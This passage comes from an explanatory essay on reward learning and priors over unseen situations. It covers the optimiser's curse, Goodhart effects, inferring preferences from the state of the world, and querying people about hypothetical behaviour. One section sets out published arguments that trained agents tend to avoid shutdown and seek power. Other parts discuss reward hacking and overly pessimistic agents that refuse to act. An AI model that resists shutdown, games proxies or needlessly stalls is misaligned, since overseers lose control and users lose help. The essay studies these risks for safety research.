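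Varying the prior shows that some of these judgements are prior-dominated. Switching between Gemma and Llama, both widely used starting points, changed the highest-scoring answer. Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake, and little depends on which scores higher. The experiment doesn't show how reward models built on either family would score a catastrophe.

### A human-like prior or an unexamined one?

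Pretraining probably gives a reward model a better prior than random weights would. Pretraining text includes people's accounts of burns, volcanoes and ruined rugs, so a network can connect lava with injury even if lava never appears in the preference data. If the comparisons then teach it that people dislike injuries, it may apply that judgement to lava. Pretraining supplies many connections like the one the designer made by hand between the terrain and the rug. The answers that Christian's team found at the top were also things people value. In Eisenstein's experiments, larger pretrained models predicted preferences between summaries more accurately from the same comparisons, though the responses were of familiar kinds.

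But developers choose a base model mainly for its abilities, not for how its prior judges unfamiliar situations, and the same choice brings a leaning towards freedom or love that they may not know about. Even changing the random seed changed which summary ranked highest. The connections in text also reflect what people have written, so they help most with hazards people already know. A network may treat a hazard that nobody has described like whatever it superficially resembles.

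The two readings are compatible, since a prior can be mostly sensible and still wrong about the one state that matters. Developers can examine parts of the prior, as Christian's team did, by scoring answers to questions that the preference data don't cover. They can also vary it by training reward models from several base models on the same comparisons. If the resulting models all rank the same action highest, the base models may be right or may have picked up the same error from similar text.

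## Why greater capability could make the prior matter more

A cleaning robot whose designer forgot about lava will probably never meet any. A more capable machine may meet many things its designers didn't think of, and could do more harm if it misjudged them. The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. More capable agents reach more situations that nobody considered.
2. Evidence about the true reward is thin in those situations.
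3. More is at stake there.
4. An agent that searches for high rewards tends to pick out whatever its prior overrates.
5. So the prior decides the agent's most consequential actions.

Each of the first four claims is true in some cases. The conclusion needs them to be true of the same cases.

### More situations, less evidence

An agent with four possible actions at each step can follow 1,024 different sequences of five actions, and more than a million sequences of ten. A designer with time to check 1,000 sequences can cover nearly all of the five-action sequences but less than 0.1 per cent of the ten-action ones.

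Greater capability doesn't always take an agent into situations its designers never imagined. A better planner may find an ordinary route that a worse one missed, and designers can restrict which tools an agent has.

Developers often judge a learned reward by its average error on situations like those in training. A low average says little about rare situations. If the average error is ε and a situation makes up a share p of the training data, then

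error in that situation ≤ ε / p

because a larger error would push the average above ε by itself. With an average error of 0.01, the error is at most 0.1 in a situation that makes up a tenth of the data, but could be 10,000 in one that makes up a millionth. There is no limit for a situation that never occurred.

The agent's regret is the true reward of the best available situation minus that of the one it chooses. If it chooses the situation with the highest estimate, its regret is at most the sum of the errors for those two situations, which can't exceed ε divided by the smaller of their shares. Low training error therefore guarantees a good choice only if both situations were common enough in training. If developers reduce the average error tenfold while the agent moves to situations ten times rarer, the guarantee doesn't improve.

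Developers can also limit how far the agent departs from its behaviour in training. If no situation becomes more than k times as common as it was in training, the average error is at most k × ε. Penalties that keep a language model close to its starting point have a similar purpose. But a small k also rules out large improvements.

These are limits on the worst case, and a learned reward may do much better. That depends on how it extrapolates, for example whether it continues a trend or drifts towards a constant, and the average training error doesn't show which it will do.

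### Are the new situations the dangerous ones?

Designers have good reason to leave the most dangerous situations out of training, because staging them would be dangerous. For example, they wouldn't flood a house to test a cleaning robot. Simulating a flood is safer, but someone has to think of floods first. Serious situations are therefore probably overrepresented among those missing from training, although most of the situations nobody considered are probably as minor as a new wallpaper pattern.

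Higher stakes don't always make the prior more decisive. In the shortcut example, raising the possible loss from 100 to 10,000 lowers the threshold for crossing from 4 per cent to 0.04 per cent, so the detour is better for every prior between 1 and 10 per cent. The choice would still depend on the prior if someone could defend one below 0.04 per cent.

A more capable agent may also have more to gain. If taking the detour would lose 400, perhaps because people are waiting for help on the far side, the threshold goes back up to 4 per cent and the priors again lead to different decisions. The difficult cases are those where the agent could do great good or great harm and the evidence doesn't show which.

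### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three routes all have a true reward of zero. The robot's estimate for each has an independent error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so no single estimate is biased. But the highest of the three is about 0.85 on average, so a robot that chooses that route and trusts the estimate will on average expect 0.85 more reward than it gets. This is because choosing the highest estimate favours options with positive errors, an effect Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

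The highest error averages about 1.5 among 10 options and 3.2 among 1,000, so searching a hundred times as many options roughly doubles it. The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. According to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), if three options have true values 1 apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. If the values are 3 apart, those figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent.

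The curse also makes the agent favour unfamiliar options, because its estimates for them tend to have larger errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for ten familiar routes and 1 for ten unfamiliar ones. If all twenty routes are really worth zero, a robot that takes its estimates at face value will choose an unfamiliar one more than 99 times in 100. More generally, an agent that maximises a proxy seeks out the places where the proxy most exceeds what people value. *Goodhart's Curse* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with that name for this problem.

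### What a correct prior can and cannot do

Smith and Winkler's remedy, as *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains, is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. If both the true rewards and the errors follow bell curves centred on zero, the calculation is

corrected estimate = estimate × T² / (T² + E²)

where T is the standard deviation of the true rewards and E is that of the errors. The less reliable the estimates, the more the formula reduces them. If T and E are right, the chosen option is worth what the agent expects on average, however many options it searched.

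The agent can use the estimates themselves to help choose T and E. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options' true values as draws from a common distribution. But without feedback, the agent can learn only the total spread of the estimates. Suppose a robot's estimates for many unfamiliar routes have a standard deviation of about 3.2. Under a trusting prior, T is 3 and E is 1, so the robot should keep nine tenths of each estimate. Under a sceptical prior, T is 1 and E is 3, so it should keep only one tenth. Both priors predict the same spread, so looking at more estimates would not show which is right.

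| Unfamiliar routes searched | Highest estimate, on average | Corrected with the trusting prior | Corrected with the sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.0 |

Now suppose a familiar route is worth 6. A robot that can search only ten unfamiliar routes will usually take the familiar one under either prior, so the choice of prior makes little difference. A robot that can search 1,000 will almost always take an unfamiliar route under the trusting prior and the familiar one under the sceptical prior. If the trusting prior is wrong, the more capable robot gets about 1 instead of 6. If the sceptical prior is wrong, it gets 6 instead of about 9.

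The *AISC team report*, by a group from a 2023 research programme, comes to a similar view. An agent with ideal beliefs can do no better than maximise expected value. But its best actions usually lie away from those the designers have data about, so it relies heavily on prior information about how far to trust the proxy. In one of the group's simulations, where the size of the errors varied between actions, the very highest proxy scores came mostly from the noisiest estimates, and the expected true value of those actions fell back towards the average. An agent that knew this would choose an action with a more moderate score.

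The damage from trusting a proxy too much also depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* analyses a language model trained to maximise a learned reward minus a penalty for departing from its starting point. If very large errors are rare enough, weakening the penalty can increase the true value without limit. If they are more common, some ways of behaving get arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model.

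Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, argues that an agent can sacrifice the true reward even if that reward is among its candidates. Suppose the true reward has a 40 per cent probability. A plan that lowers it by 10 and raises all the other candidates by 8 raises the expected reward by −4 + 4.8 = 0.8, so the agent prefers that plan. A wider search is more likely to find such a plan. Demski grants that candidates which fit the same data will often agree, which makes these plans harder to find, but the data don't make the candidates agree in situations the data don't cover. One reply to his essay is that the value people place on an outcome may fall steeply when something essential is lost. If designers build this into the candidates, the loss of 10 might become a loss of 100, and the agent would reject the plan.

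### Goals that fit the same training

A similar problem can arise in a trained network that never calculates a posterior. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines training-compatible goals as those under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both training-compatible.

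The agent then faces a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. Suppose carrying on lets a robot settle in any of five rooms, none of which appeared in training. With a discount factor of 0.9, a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. Shutting down gives its reward only once. If a goal gives 20 for shutting down and 1 per step in any room, the robot shuts down.

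If we swap the reward for shutting down with the reward for one of the rooms, staying in that room is worth 200 and shutting down is worth 1, so the robot doesn't shut down. Neither the room nor the shutdown state appeared in training, so the new goal fits the training exactly as well as the old one.

The robot could swap any of the five rooms like this, so for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least five favour carrying on. With n such rooms, and leaving ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour carrying on. If training picks one of these goals at random, the robot is at least 83 per cent likely to avoid shutdown with 5 rooms, and at least 99 per cent likely with 99. A more far-sighted agent can find more places worth staying in, which raises the proportion further.

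The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that no reward is negative, and that the new situation doesn't lead back to any state from training. The ban on negative rewards matters a great deal. If every room carried a penalty of 1 per step, the robot would lose 10 by staying, so it would shut down even if the penalty for shutting down were 5.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to pick any compatible goal, which is a prior. If the learning process instead made each of the five swapped goals only a fiftieth as likely as the original, the five together would be a tenth as likely as the original, and the robot would shut down about 91 per cent of the time. A preference for simple goals might not make the swapped goals so unlikely, because swapping two rewards may barely lengthen a goal's description. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that training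 can leave the robot's response to shutdown undetermined than that the robot will resist.

Averaging over the goals wouldn't avoid the difficulty. If the prior treats shutdown and the rooms alike, each has the same average reward. When that average is positive, the robot gets more by staying in a room and collecting the reward repeatedly than by shutting down and collecting it once.

### When different priors favour power

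The counting argument comes from Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its goal can change what it does. In their Pac-Man example, going left means death and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. For each goal that ranks death highest, swapping death with either the cherry or the apple produces a goal that ranks that fruit highest. The argument doesn't require the agent to plan perfectly, but an agent that always goes left, whatever its goal, is not retargetable.

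Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful and impressive learning methods will be more retargetable. Developers want to direct a general system to many tasks, which is difficult if its behaviour hardly depends on its goal. If Turner and Tadepalli are right, more capable systems would tend more strongly to keep their options open, although they have not measured such a trend.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much one can predict without choosing a particular prior over goals. He allows any prior that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of goals and gives no probability to complete indifference. Under every such prior, the agent is more likely to choose a position that offers everything an alternative does and something more. Real choices are seldom like this, because they usually close off some possibilities while opening others.

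Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, at about 11 per cent each. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the others equally likely. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, because it can rule the disaster out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because it has a 25 per cent chance of getting it instead of 11. Which choice is more likely depends on how common each kind of agent is. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict agents' choices in every case like this.

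The predictions become more reliable if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would then do better by trying to take that power, unless its prospects are already very good or it would lose a lot by trying. Varying the prior within Tarsney's class might then make little difference to the agent's choice, which would be the one people have most reason to fear. A prior that made an aversion to seizing power likely could lead to a different choice. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of them.

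### What capability also improves

A more capable agent should be better at working out what people want. It can draw on everything people have written about burns and volcanoes, and notice what a less capable agent would miss in a designer's instructions. This may narrow the range of defensible priors considerably, but the agent still can't extract information that the evidence doesn't contain. An agent that defers to people only while it is uncertain may also stop deferring once it thinks it has learned enough. And an agent can understand what people want without pursuing it. A system that learned to reach the end of the level could know that its designers wanted the coin and still head for the end of the level.

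Greater capability can also reduce the optimiser's curse. One comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggests spending the most effort on the options that look best and trying to show that they are not. A faster agent can run more of these checks. They help if further study would expose the error, but a robot can't learn whether its designer minds it crossing the lava by mapping the lava more accurately.

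Many new situations are also new only in their details. A designer who has taught a robot to avoid injuring people may not need to mention every substance that burns. Another reply to Demski makes a related point, that designers don't have to foresee every future problem if they can define something that will recognise a problem when it occurs. This could remove much of the difficulty, provided the robot learned the concept its designer intended. "Avoid injury" and "avoid visible injury" might both fit the training examples, and the prior would again determine which one the robot learned.

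Gradual deployment is probably the best reply, because it supplies the missing evidence. If a robot first meets a small patch of lava while its owner is watching, her reaction is direct evidence about the weight that training left undetermined. Developers can then extend the robot's range a little and repeat the process.

This works less well for rare disasters. After n trials without one, a standard 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of a disaster per trial is about 3/n. A thousand uneventful trials would bring the limit down to 0.3 per cent, but it would take about 7,500 to reach the 0.04 per cent threshold in the shortcut example. Developers also can't learn much from gradual deployment about a mistake that nobody could undo, or about opportunities that appear only once an agent is powerful enough to take them. The argument that the prior will decide the most consequential actions is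 strongest in these cases.

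## Where a better prior could come from

When gradual testing can't supply the missing evidence, the designer still has to give the agent a prior. In the shortcut example, the detour leaves the robot with a reward of 6 out of 10, so a robot that plans for the average outcome crosses the unfamiliar terrain unless its prior gives the terrain an average penalty of more than 4.

### Symmetric and lopsided priors

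Under the easiest prior, a surprise is as likely to bring a bonus as a penalty of the same size. The average penalty is therefore zero, so the robot crosses.

Researchers still choose priors for convenience. *Preference Construction* (2025), which describes how to infer someone's preferences from a series of comparisons, assumes "for simplicity" that all candidate preference models are equally likely. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) replaces an intractable prior with a fixed, uninformative one, and gives it less weight as evidence accumulates. These choices do little harm when there is relevant evidence, but there is none about terrain that never appears in the data.

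As Hadfield-Menell and Filan agreed, allowing for disasters takes a heavier tail on the bad side only. Suppose the terrain has a 5 per cent chance of carrying a penalty of 10 or more, and otherwise counts for nothing. The number a sets how quickly larger penalties become less likely:

P(penalty > x) = 0.05 × (10 / x)^a, for any x of at least 10

average penalty = 0.05 × 10 × a / (a − 1), if a is more than 1

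If a is 2, the average penalty is 1 and the robot crosses. If a is 1.1, the average is 5.5 and it takes the detour. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite and the robot never crosses, however long the detour. The first two priors differ mostly in extreme cases. A penalty above 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 200,000 under the first and about 1 in 3,200 under the second, and the designer is unlikely to have data that could show which is right. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that by this stage you are adjusting the mathematics to get the behaviour you want, and that it might be easier to change the robot's objective directly.

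### Simple explanations of behaviour

A simplicity prior favours rewards with short descriptions, typically by halving a candidate's probability for each extra bit in its description. Using one assumes that what people want can be described briefly. In the shortcut example, the shortest reward that fits the training data leaves out the terrain. If adding a disaster takes 5 more bits, its probability is 1/33, or 3 per cent, and the robot crosses. If it takes 4, the probability is 1/17, about 6 per cent, and the robot takes the detour. The number of bits depends on the language the designer chooses for the descriptions. A bonus of 100 also takes about as many bits to write as a penalty of 100, so if the candidates include both, the average returns to roughly zero.

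Simplicity also fails in a more basic way, as Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) show in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the behaviour. To set aside any shortage of data, they assume that it can already predict everything she will do. Suppose she always goes round her rug. Each row below explains this perfectly:

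| What the owner wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| A clean rug | Sensibly, with human biases |
| Nothing | Goes round the rug whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing what she does | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| A dirty rug | Acts as if she wanted the opposite |

More generally, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway. Mindermann and Armstrong then apply an earlier no-free-lunch theorem, a kind of result showing that no method does well without assumptions. Whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. Watching the owner in more environments wouldn't necessarily help, and neither would listening to her, since speech is also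 behaviour that a planner produces.

One might hope that the strange rows are too complicated to take seriously. Write K for the length of the shortest program that produces something. Running a planner on a reward gives the behaviour, so

K(behaviour) ≤ K(planner and reward) + a few bits

This holds for every row, including the simplest. The middle three rows take only a short extra instruction once the behaviour is known, so

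K(strange row) ≤ K(behaviour) + a few bits

Together, these make the strange rows at most a few bits longer than the simplest explanation available. The last row, which would lead a robot to try to dirty the rug, needs only two minus signs added to the first. If those add 5 bits, the last row starts with at least 1/32 of the first row's probability, and no observation of her behaviour can reduce that ratio.

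The argument requires a programming language that can express these operations briefly, and someone could design a language in which the sensible row is the shortest. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that in any reasonable language the sensible row is much longer than the strange ones. A sensible account has to specify each bias precisely, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational. If the conjecture holds, a simplicity prior favours the strange rows outright, and even if it doesn't, the reversed row is about as simple as the sensible one.

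Preference learning can still work despite the theorem. The noisily rational model avoids the problem by fixing the planner, but it is wrong when people make systematic mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions of this kind normative, because observation alone can't establish them. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants, so people must already share such assumptions, and a few of these assumptions might be enough.

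### The rule for updating

In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong further argues that a prior over rewards is of little use until someone specifies how behaviour bears on rewards, and that this specification contains almost the whole problem. Suppose a robot assumes that a person knows what she wants and acts on it, apart from random slips. It can predict that if it gives her heroin, she will ask for more. Under its assumption, the request shows that she likes heroin, so drugging her looks like an efficient way to satisfy her. The designer needs a joint prior over rewards and planners, which amounts to the same normative assumptions as before.

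In the comments, Rohin Shah objected to one part of this. A robot that maximises expected reward under its own prior gains nothing by rigging its own learning, because it can't expect its beliefs to shift in a direction it can already predict. Rigging helps only when one system acts and a separate, less informed system does the estimating. But Shah accepted that a robot with a false model of people might try heroin on someone, conclude that she loved it, and give her more. Armstrong's example could therefore still happen by mistake, whether or not a robot could do it deliberately.

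His conclusion is too strong when applied to the shortcut. If nothing anyone has done is relevant to the terrain, no updating rule can help, and the prior determines the answer. But a different rule may be able to use evidence that the usual one can't.

### A world that people have already arranged

People have long arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and evolution had already adapted them to life on Earth, so a large or random change is more likely to make things worse than better. If an unfamiliar state were clearly good and easy to reach, someone would probably have brought it about already. This reasoning supports a pessimistic prior, which gives unfamiliar states a low average value and puts most of the uncertainty on the bad side. If the average penalty is above 4, the robot takes the detour.

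The same pessimism can stop the robot from doing anything. Suppose every unfamiliar thing has a 5 per cent chance of incurring a penalty of 100, so its average penalty is 5. A job worth 10 is not worth doing if it involves three unfamiliar things, and in a new home almost everything is unfamiliar. A powerful agent with this prior and little experience might refuse to act at all, or ask people to switch it off. Making the prior less pessimistic would give up the protection, but more experience in safe settings would leave fewer things unfamiliar.

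Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, replaced this general suspicion of change with an inference about which changes people mind. Their robot observes the world as it is when the robot is first switched on, and considers how a person with each candidate reward might have left it that way:

P(state | reward) = sum of P(path | reward) over every path that ends in that state

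Suppose the unfamiliar terrain lies between the owner's door and her gate, and has no footprints after a month. If she thought crossing it would be a disaster, there would be no footprints. If she didn't mind crossing it, there would be a 90 per cent chance of seeing some. The probability of a disaster then rises from 3 per cent to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1), or about 24 per cent, and the robot takes the detour. If the terrain lies somewhere she would never walk, the missing footprints are equally likely whether or not she minds, and the probability stays at 3 per cent.

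Shah and colleagues tested the idea on small grids. They compared it with following the written reward literally and with two penalties for side effects, one for any change in the measured features and one for actions that make states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

| Test | Written reward only | Penalise changes | Penalise lost options | Infer from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
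| Vase in the robot's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train moving on a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
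| Vase far from the person's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second test, the robot that penalised changes broke the train at once to keep it from moving, while the robot that inferred preferences from the state left the train alone. That robot also picked apples because it found two in a basket that had been empty.

The last test is the closest to the lava problem. Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so its survival wasn't evidence that she valued it, and the robot broke it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where she had started, it avoided the vase. Some of the starting points it now considered would have taken her past the vase, so finding it intact became evidence that she valued it. That evidence is only as good as the assumption that she might have started at one of those points.

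The robot must also assume how long she has been active. If it overestimates this, it still learns what to leave alone but underestimates what she wants done, because picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests she doesn't care much about them. Some preferences leave no trace of effort. For example, Shah and colleagues note that their method would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because people didn't put it there. They say this limitation matters little for household robots but might matter for more capable systems.

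These grids came with hand-written features and known rules. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the idea to simulated robots. They trained one network to find the features, and others to infer the actions and earlier states that probably led to an observed state. From a single snapshot, their method learned to balance a two-legged runner on its front leg. With ten snapshots of the runner moving forwards, the method scored 6,917, against 13,236 for a system trained on the true reward. For running backwards, though, simply seeking states that resembled one snapshot scored 12,443, against 5,730 for the full method. The snapshots came from trained programs, so the experiment tests the calculation but provides little evidence about human wishes. Lindner and colleagues add that a messy room may only mean its owner has been busy, and that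 several people with different wishes shape most real places.

### Asking a language model for a prior

A designer can also ask a language model how people are likely to feel about the terrain. The model may put the chance that crossing would upset someone well above 4 per cent for wet cement and well below it for short grass. This assumes that people have written about the terrain or something relevantly similar, and that the description given to the model mentions what matters. These estimates are explicit, so the designer can read and correct them, unlike the values that reward models inherit by accident from pretraining.

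*Agentic-Priors* (2026) measured how much such a prior helps predict the choices of a person the system has no data on. It compared the language model's prior with an uninformed one on seven datasets, covering subjects such as cars and beer. On three datasets, a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy, although the language model's prior still led to better probabilities. On another three, the language model's prior still led by 2 to 4 percentage points at the end. Models fitted to the choices of many other people did better than both.

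The language model supplied a best guess for each weight, but its prior treated errors in different weights as unrelated. The models fitted to other people did better because they also recorded which preferences tend to go together. When the researchers added these links to the language model's estimates, learning was faster on six of the seven datasets. On four, accuracy came within about a point of that of the models fitted to other people. Such links also matter for unfamiliar terrain. Earlier, two designers disagreed about whether an owner who protects her rug is more or less likely to mind about the terrain. Choices by many people who have encountered both rugs and the terrain could settle that, at least for an owner who resembles them.

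Other methods use a language model to select what the reward should depend on. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to hand over a mug near a person, a table and a laptop. A language model read an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marked which of 19 measurements mattered. Training then penalised the reward function whenever random changes to the other measurements altered its output. The method did up to 15 per cent better than earlier language-based methods and used up to 4.7 times less data.

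This kind of prior could make a forgotten hazard worse. If the instruction concerns a laptop and the language model marks the floor as irrelevant, training makes the reward function ignore the floor. The robot then takes the shortcut confidently, where a less informed robot might have been unsure. Hwang and colleagues penalise sensitivity to measurements marked irrelevant rather than delete them, because deletion would make marking errors more damaging, but the penalty still trains the reward function to disregard the floor.

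*GRACE* (2025) has a language model write the whole reward as code from demonstrations. It recovered rewards accurately in BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions, but did worse when states were long lists of numbers. A designer can at least search the code for any mention of lava. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), the system shows people plain-language statements of what it would infer after each choice they make. They confirm or edit the statements, and the system centres its prior on their answers. An owner could correct "she wants to protect the rug" to "she wants to protect any soft surface", which her choices alone would never have shown, but she can correct only the statements that the system shows her.

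### Information and caution

A prior can make the robot take the detour because it contains information about the terrain, or because the designer chose it to get that result. Missing footprints, other people's choices and written descriptions of cement are information about the terrain. A heavier lower tail may mostly reflect caution, though the argument that people have already improved their surroundings gives it some factual support.

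One way to tell whether a designer's prior is an estimate of risk or a preference for safety is to lengthen the detour. Doubling its penalty to 8 raises the threshold for crossing from 4 to 8 per cent. A designer who set the chance of disaster at 5 per cent because 5 per cent of similar surfaces have proved disastrous has no reason to change it. A designer who chose 5 per cent to make the robot take the detour would have to raise it above 8. Her number reflects how much she is willing to give up for safety, and if she also makes the robot plan for the worst case, she may count the same worry twice.

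The designer could test a supposedly informative prior on cases where the answer is known, by removing one familiar surface at a time from the evidence, using the prior to predict how people feel about it, and comparing the prediction with what they say. This comparison rests on the normative assumption that people's stated views are the right standard. The test also needs roughly 400 surfaces to tell a 3 per cent rate of disasters from a 5 per cent rate, and those two rates lead to opposite actions in the shortcut example.

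The surfaces in such a test are also ones that somebody thought to include, and they may be less dangerous than the ones nobody thought of. The designer could get closer to the real problem by testing a language model on hazards that people discovered only after its training data ended. The model would have to judge each hazard from a description of its properties, because its training data was written before anyone had described the danger.

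## Asking people about situations they have not seen

The robot in the shortcut example could ask its designer what she thinks of the terrain before crossing it, instead of choosing between a 3 per cent prior and a 5 per cent prior. Her answer would be a kind of evidence that training didn't contain.

### What an answer is worth

The value of a question is the expected gain from acting after the answer:

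value = (expected reward when the agent chooses after the answer) − (expected reward of the best choice now)

At p = 0.03, crossing without asking earns 7 on average. If the robot asks first and the designer always answers truthfully, it will cross in 97 per cent of cases and earn 10, and take the detour in the other 3 per cent and earn 6. The average is then 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 6 = 9.88, so the answer is worth 9.88 − 7 = 2.88.

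| Prior probability p of a disaster | Best choice without asking | Expected reward without asking | Expected reward after asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Cross | 9.9 | 9.996 | 0.096 |
| 0.01 | Cross | 9 | 9.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.03 | Cross | 7 | 9.88 | 2.88 |
| 0.05 | Detour | 6 | 9.80 | 3.80 |
| 0.10 | Detour | 6 | 9.60 | 3.60 |

Suppose interrupting the designer counts as a loss of 1. The robot should then ask if its prior is between about 1 and 75 per cent, so people who disagree over whether the prior is 3 or 5 per cent can agree that it should ask. But a robot whose prior is 0.1 per cent will cross without asking. Higher stakes make asking worthwhile at lower probabilities. If the possible loss from crossing were 10,000, the robot should ask whenever p was above about 0.01 per cent.

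A robot that plans for the average over its candidate rewards and counts the benefit of later information will ask questions without being programmed to. But the terrain must matter under at least one of those candidates. If they all treat lava as bright dirt, no answer could change the robot's plans, so it has no reason to ask.

### Choosing questions by how much they reveal

The value of asking a question is easy to calculate when there is one question and two routes. In a realistic setting, the agent would have to work out its best behaviour after every possible answer, in environments it may know nothing about yet, so researchers use substitutes for this calculation.

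*Active Inverse Reward Design* chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward were known)

The second term screens out questions that a person would answer more or less at random.

In the paper's example, Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward until the system picks the best flight on the training list, a $7 nonstop, and doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Ordinary IRD can learn only that the $7 flight suits her best. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick an $8 daytime flight and one that would pick a $6 overnight flight. She wants neither flight, but she chooses the first reward function, which shows that she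 minds flying overnight.

The researchers tested the method on choosing flights and navigating a small grid. They trained it in one environment and evaluated it in 100 new ones. Even randomly chosen questions with few options led to better decisions than full IRD after as few as five answers, and actively chosen questions did better still. The method often recovered the true reward completely. However, the answers came from a simulated person who followed the noisily rational formula with the same β that the learner assumed.

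Even this method can't reveal preferences about lava, because Alice judges each reward function by the behaviour it produces in the training environment. Her training list included overnight flights, but Rob's training map had no lava. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest designing new training environments to reduce it.

Information gain also does not measure what is at stake. A yes-or-no question about a 3 per cent chance of disaster has an expected gain of about 0.19 bits. Asking whether the owner would like a blue or a green light on the charging dock has an expected gain of 1 bit if each answer is equally likely. A robot that ranked questions by information alone would ask about the light, much as Soares feared.

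In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the robot collect a batch of environments it meets in use, then ask a person to compare the same few reward functions in each one. On a 12 × 12 grid, the older method came close to the best possible behaviour after about 50 updates but never fully identified the reward. The batch version identified it after 10 to 30 updates, or about 40 when each of six batches introduced new features. Liampas simulated the answers, but a real person would have to answer separately for each environment, so even 10 updates would require 10 answers.

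The robot would eventually learn about lava this way, but only after acting in an environment that contained it. Liampas adds cautious planning to protect the robot until then.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

A safer approach is to ask people about lava before the robot encounters any. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called ReQueST, in which the system learns to simulate its environment and shows people behaviour from the simulation. These people label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels.

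The system generates four kinds of hypothetical behaviour. Some examples maximise the disagreement between the networks, and others differ as much as possible from what people have already labelled. Examples with the highest predicted reward expose reward hacking, because people can see when the prediction is too high. Those with the lowest predicted reward supply unsafe states that ordinary training would rarely reach.

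One test used a square map with a goal and a trap. In training the agent started in the bottom left corner and rarely came near the trap, but in the final test it started at the top right, close to the trap. The reward model first learned that moving up and to the right was good, and extended this pattern past the goal to the far corner. When asked about that corner, the simulated user labelled it neutral. After more questions, the model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Systems limited to questions about behaviour in the training environment learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

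The simulation has to be able to produce the hazard, though, and a generator trained only on images of dirt and grass might never produce one of lava. These tests made producing the hazard easy. On the map, the system could query any pair of coordinates. In another test, the reward model had to identify handwritten digits from 0 to 4 after training on 5 to 9, but the researchers had trained the image generator on all ten digits.

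Reddy and colleagues also had to decide how realistic the invented behaviour should be. The system maximises

usefulness of the question + λ × log(probability of the behaviour under the simulation)

A high λ keeps the examples realistic, but it steers the system away from improbable situations, which may include the ones its designers overlooked. A low λ worked best on the map. Fully realistic examples worked best in a car-racing game, where the new races resembled the training ones. The researchers also note that people can find strange examples hard to interpret.

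Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the method with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena, and others spent 10 hours drawing curves to rate the imagined behaviour from moment to moment. The agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge. It collected two of the three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than training an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, and most of those that did occur were falls by the contractors.

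The agent was about as safe when the researchers removed every fall from its training data and collected new feedback. People could tell when it was heading for the edge, so it could learn to avoid falling without an example of a fall. But the researchers already knew about the danger and had told the contractors to give negative rewards near it. Rahtz and colleagues assume only that a person can recognise when behaviour is unsafe or about to become so, which is the assumption most likely to fail for a hazard nobody has thought of.

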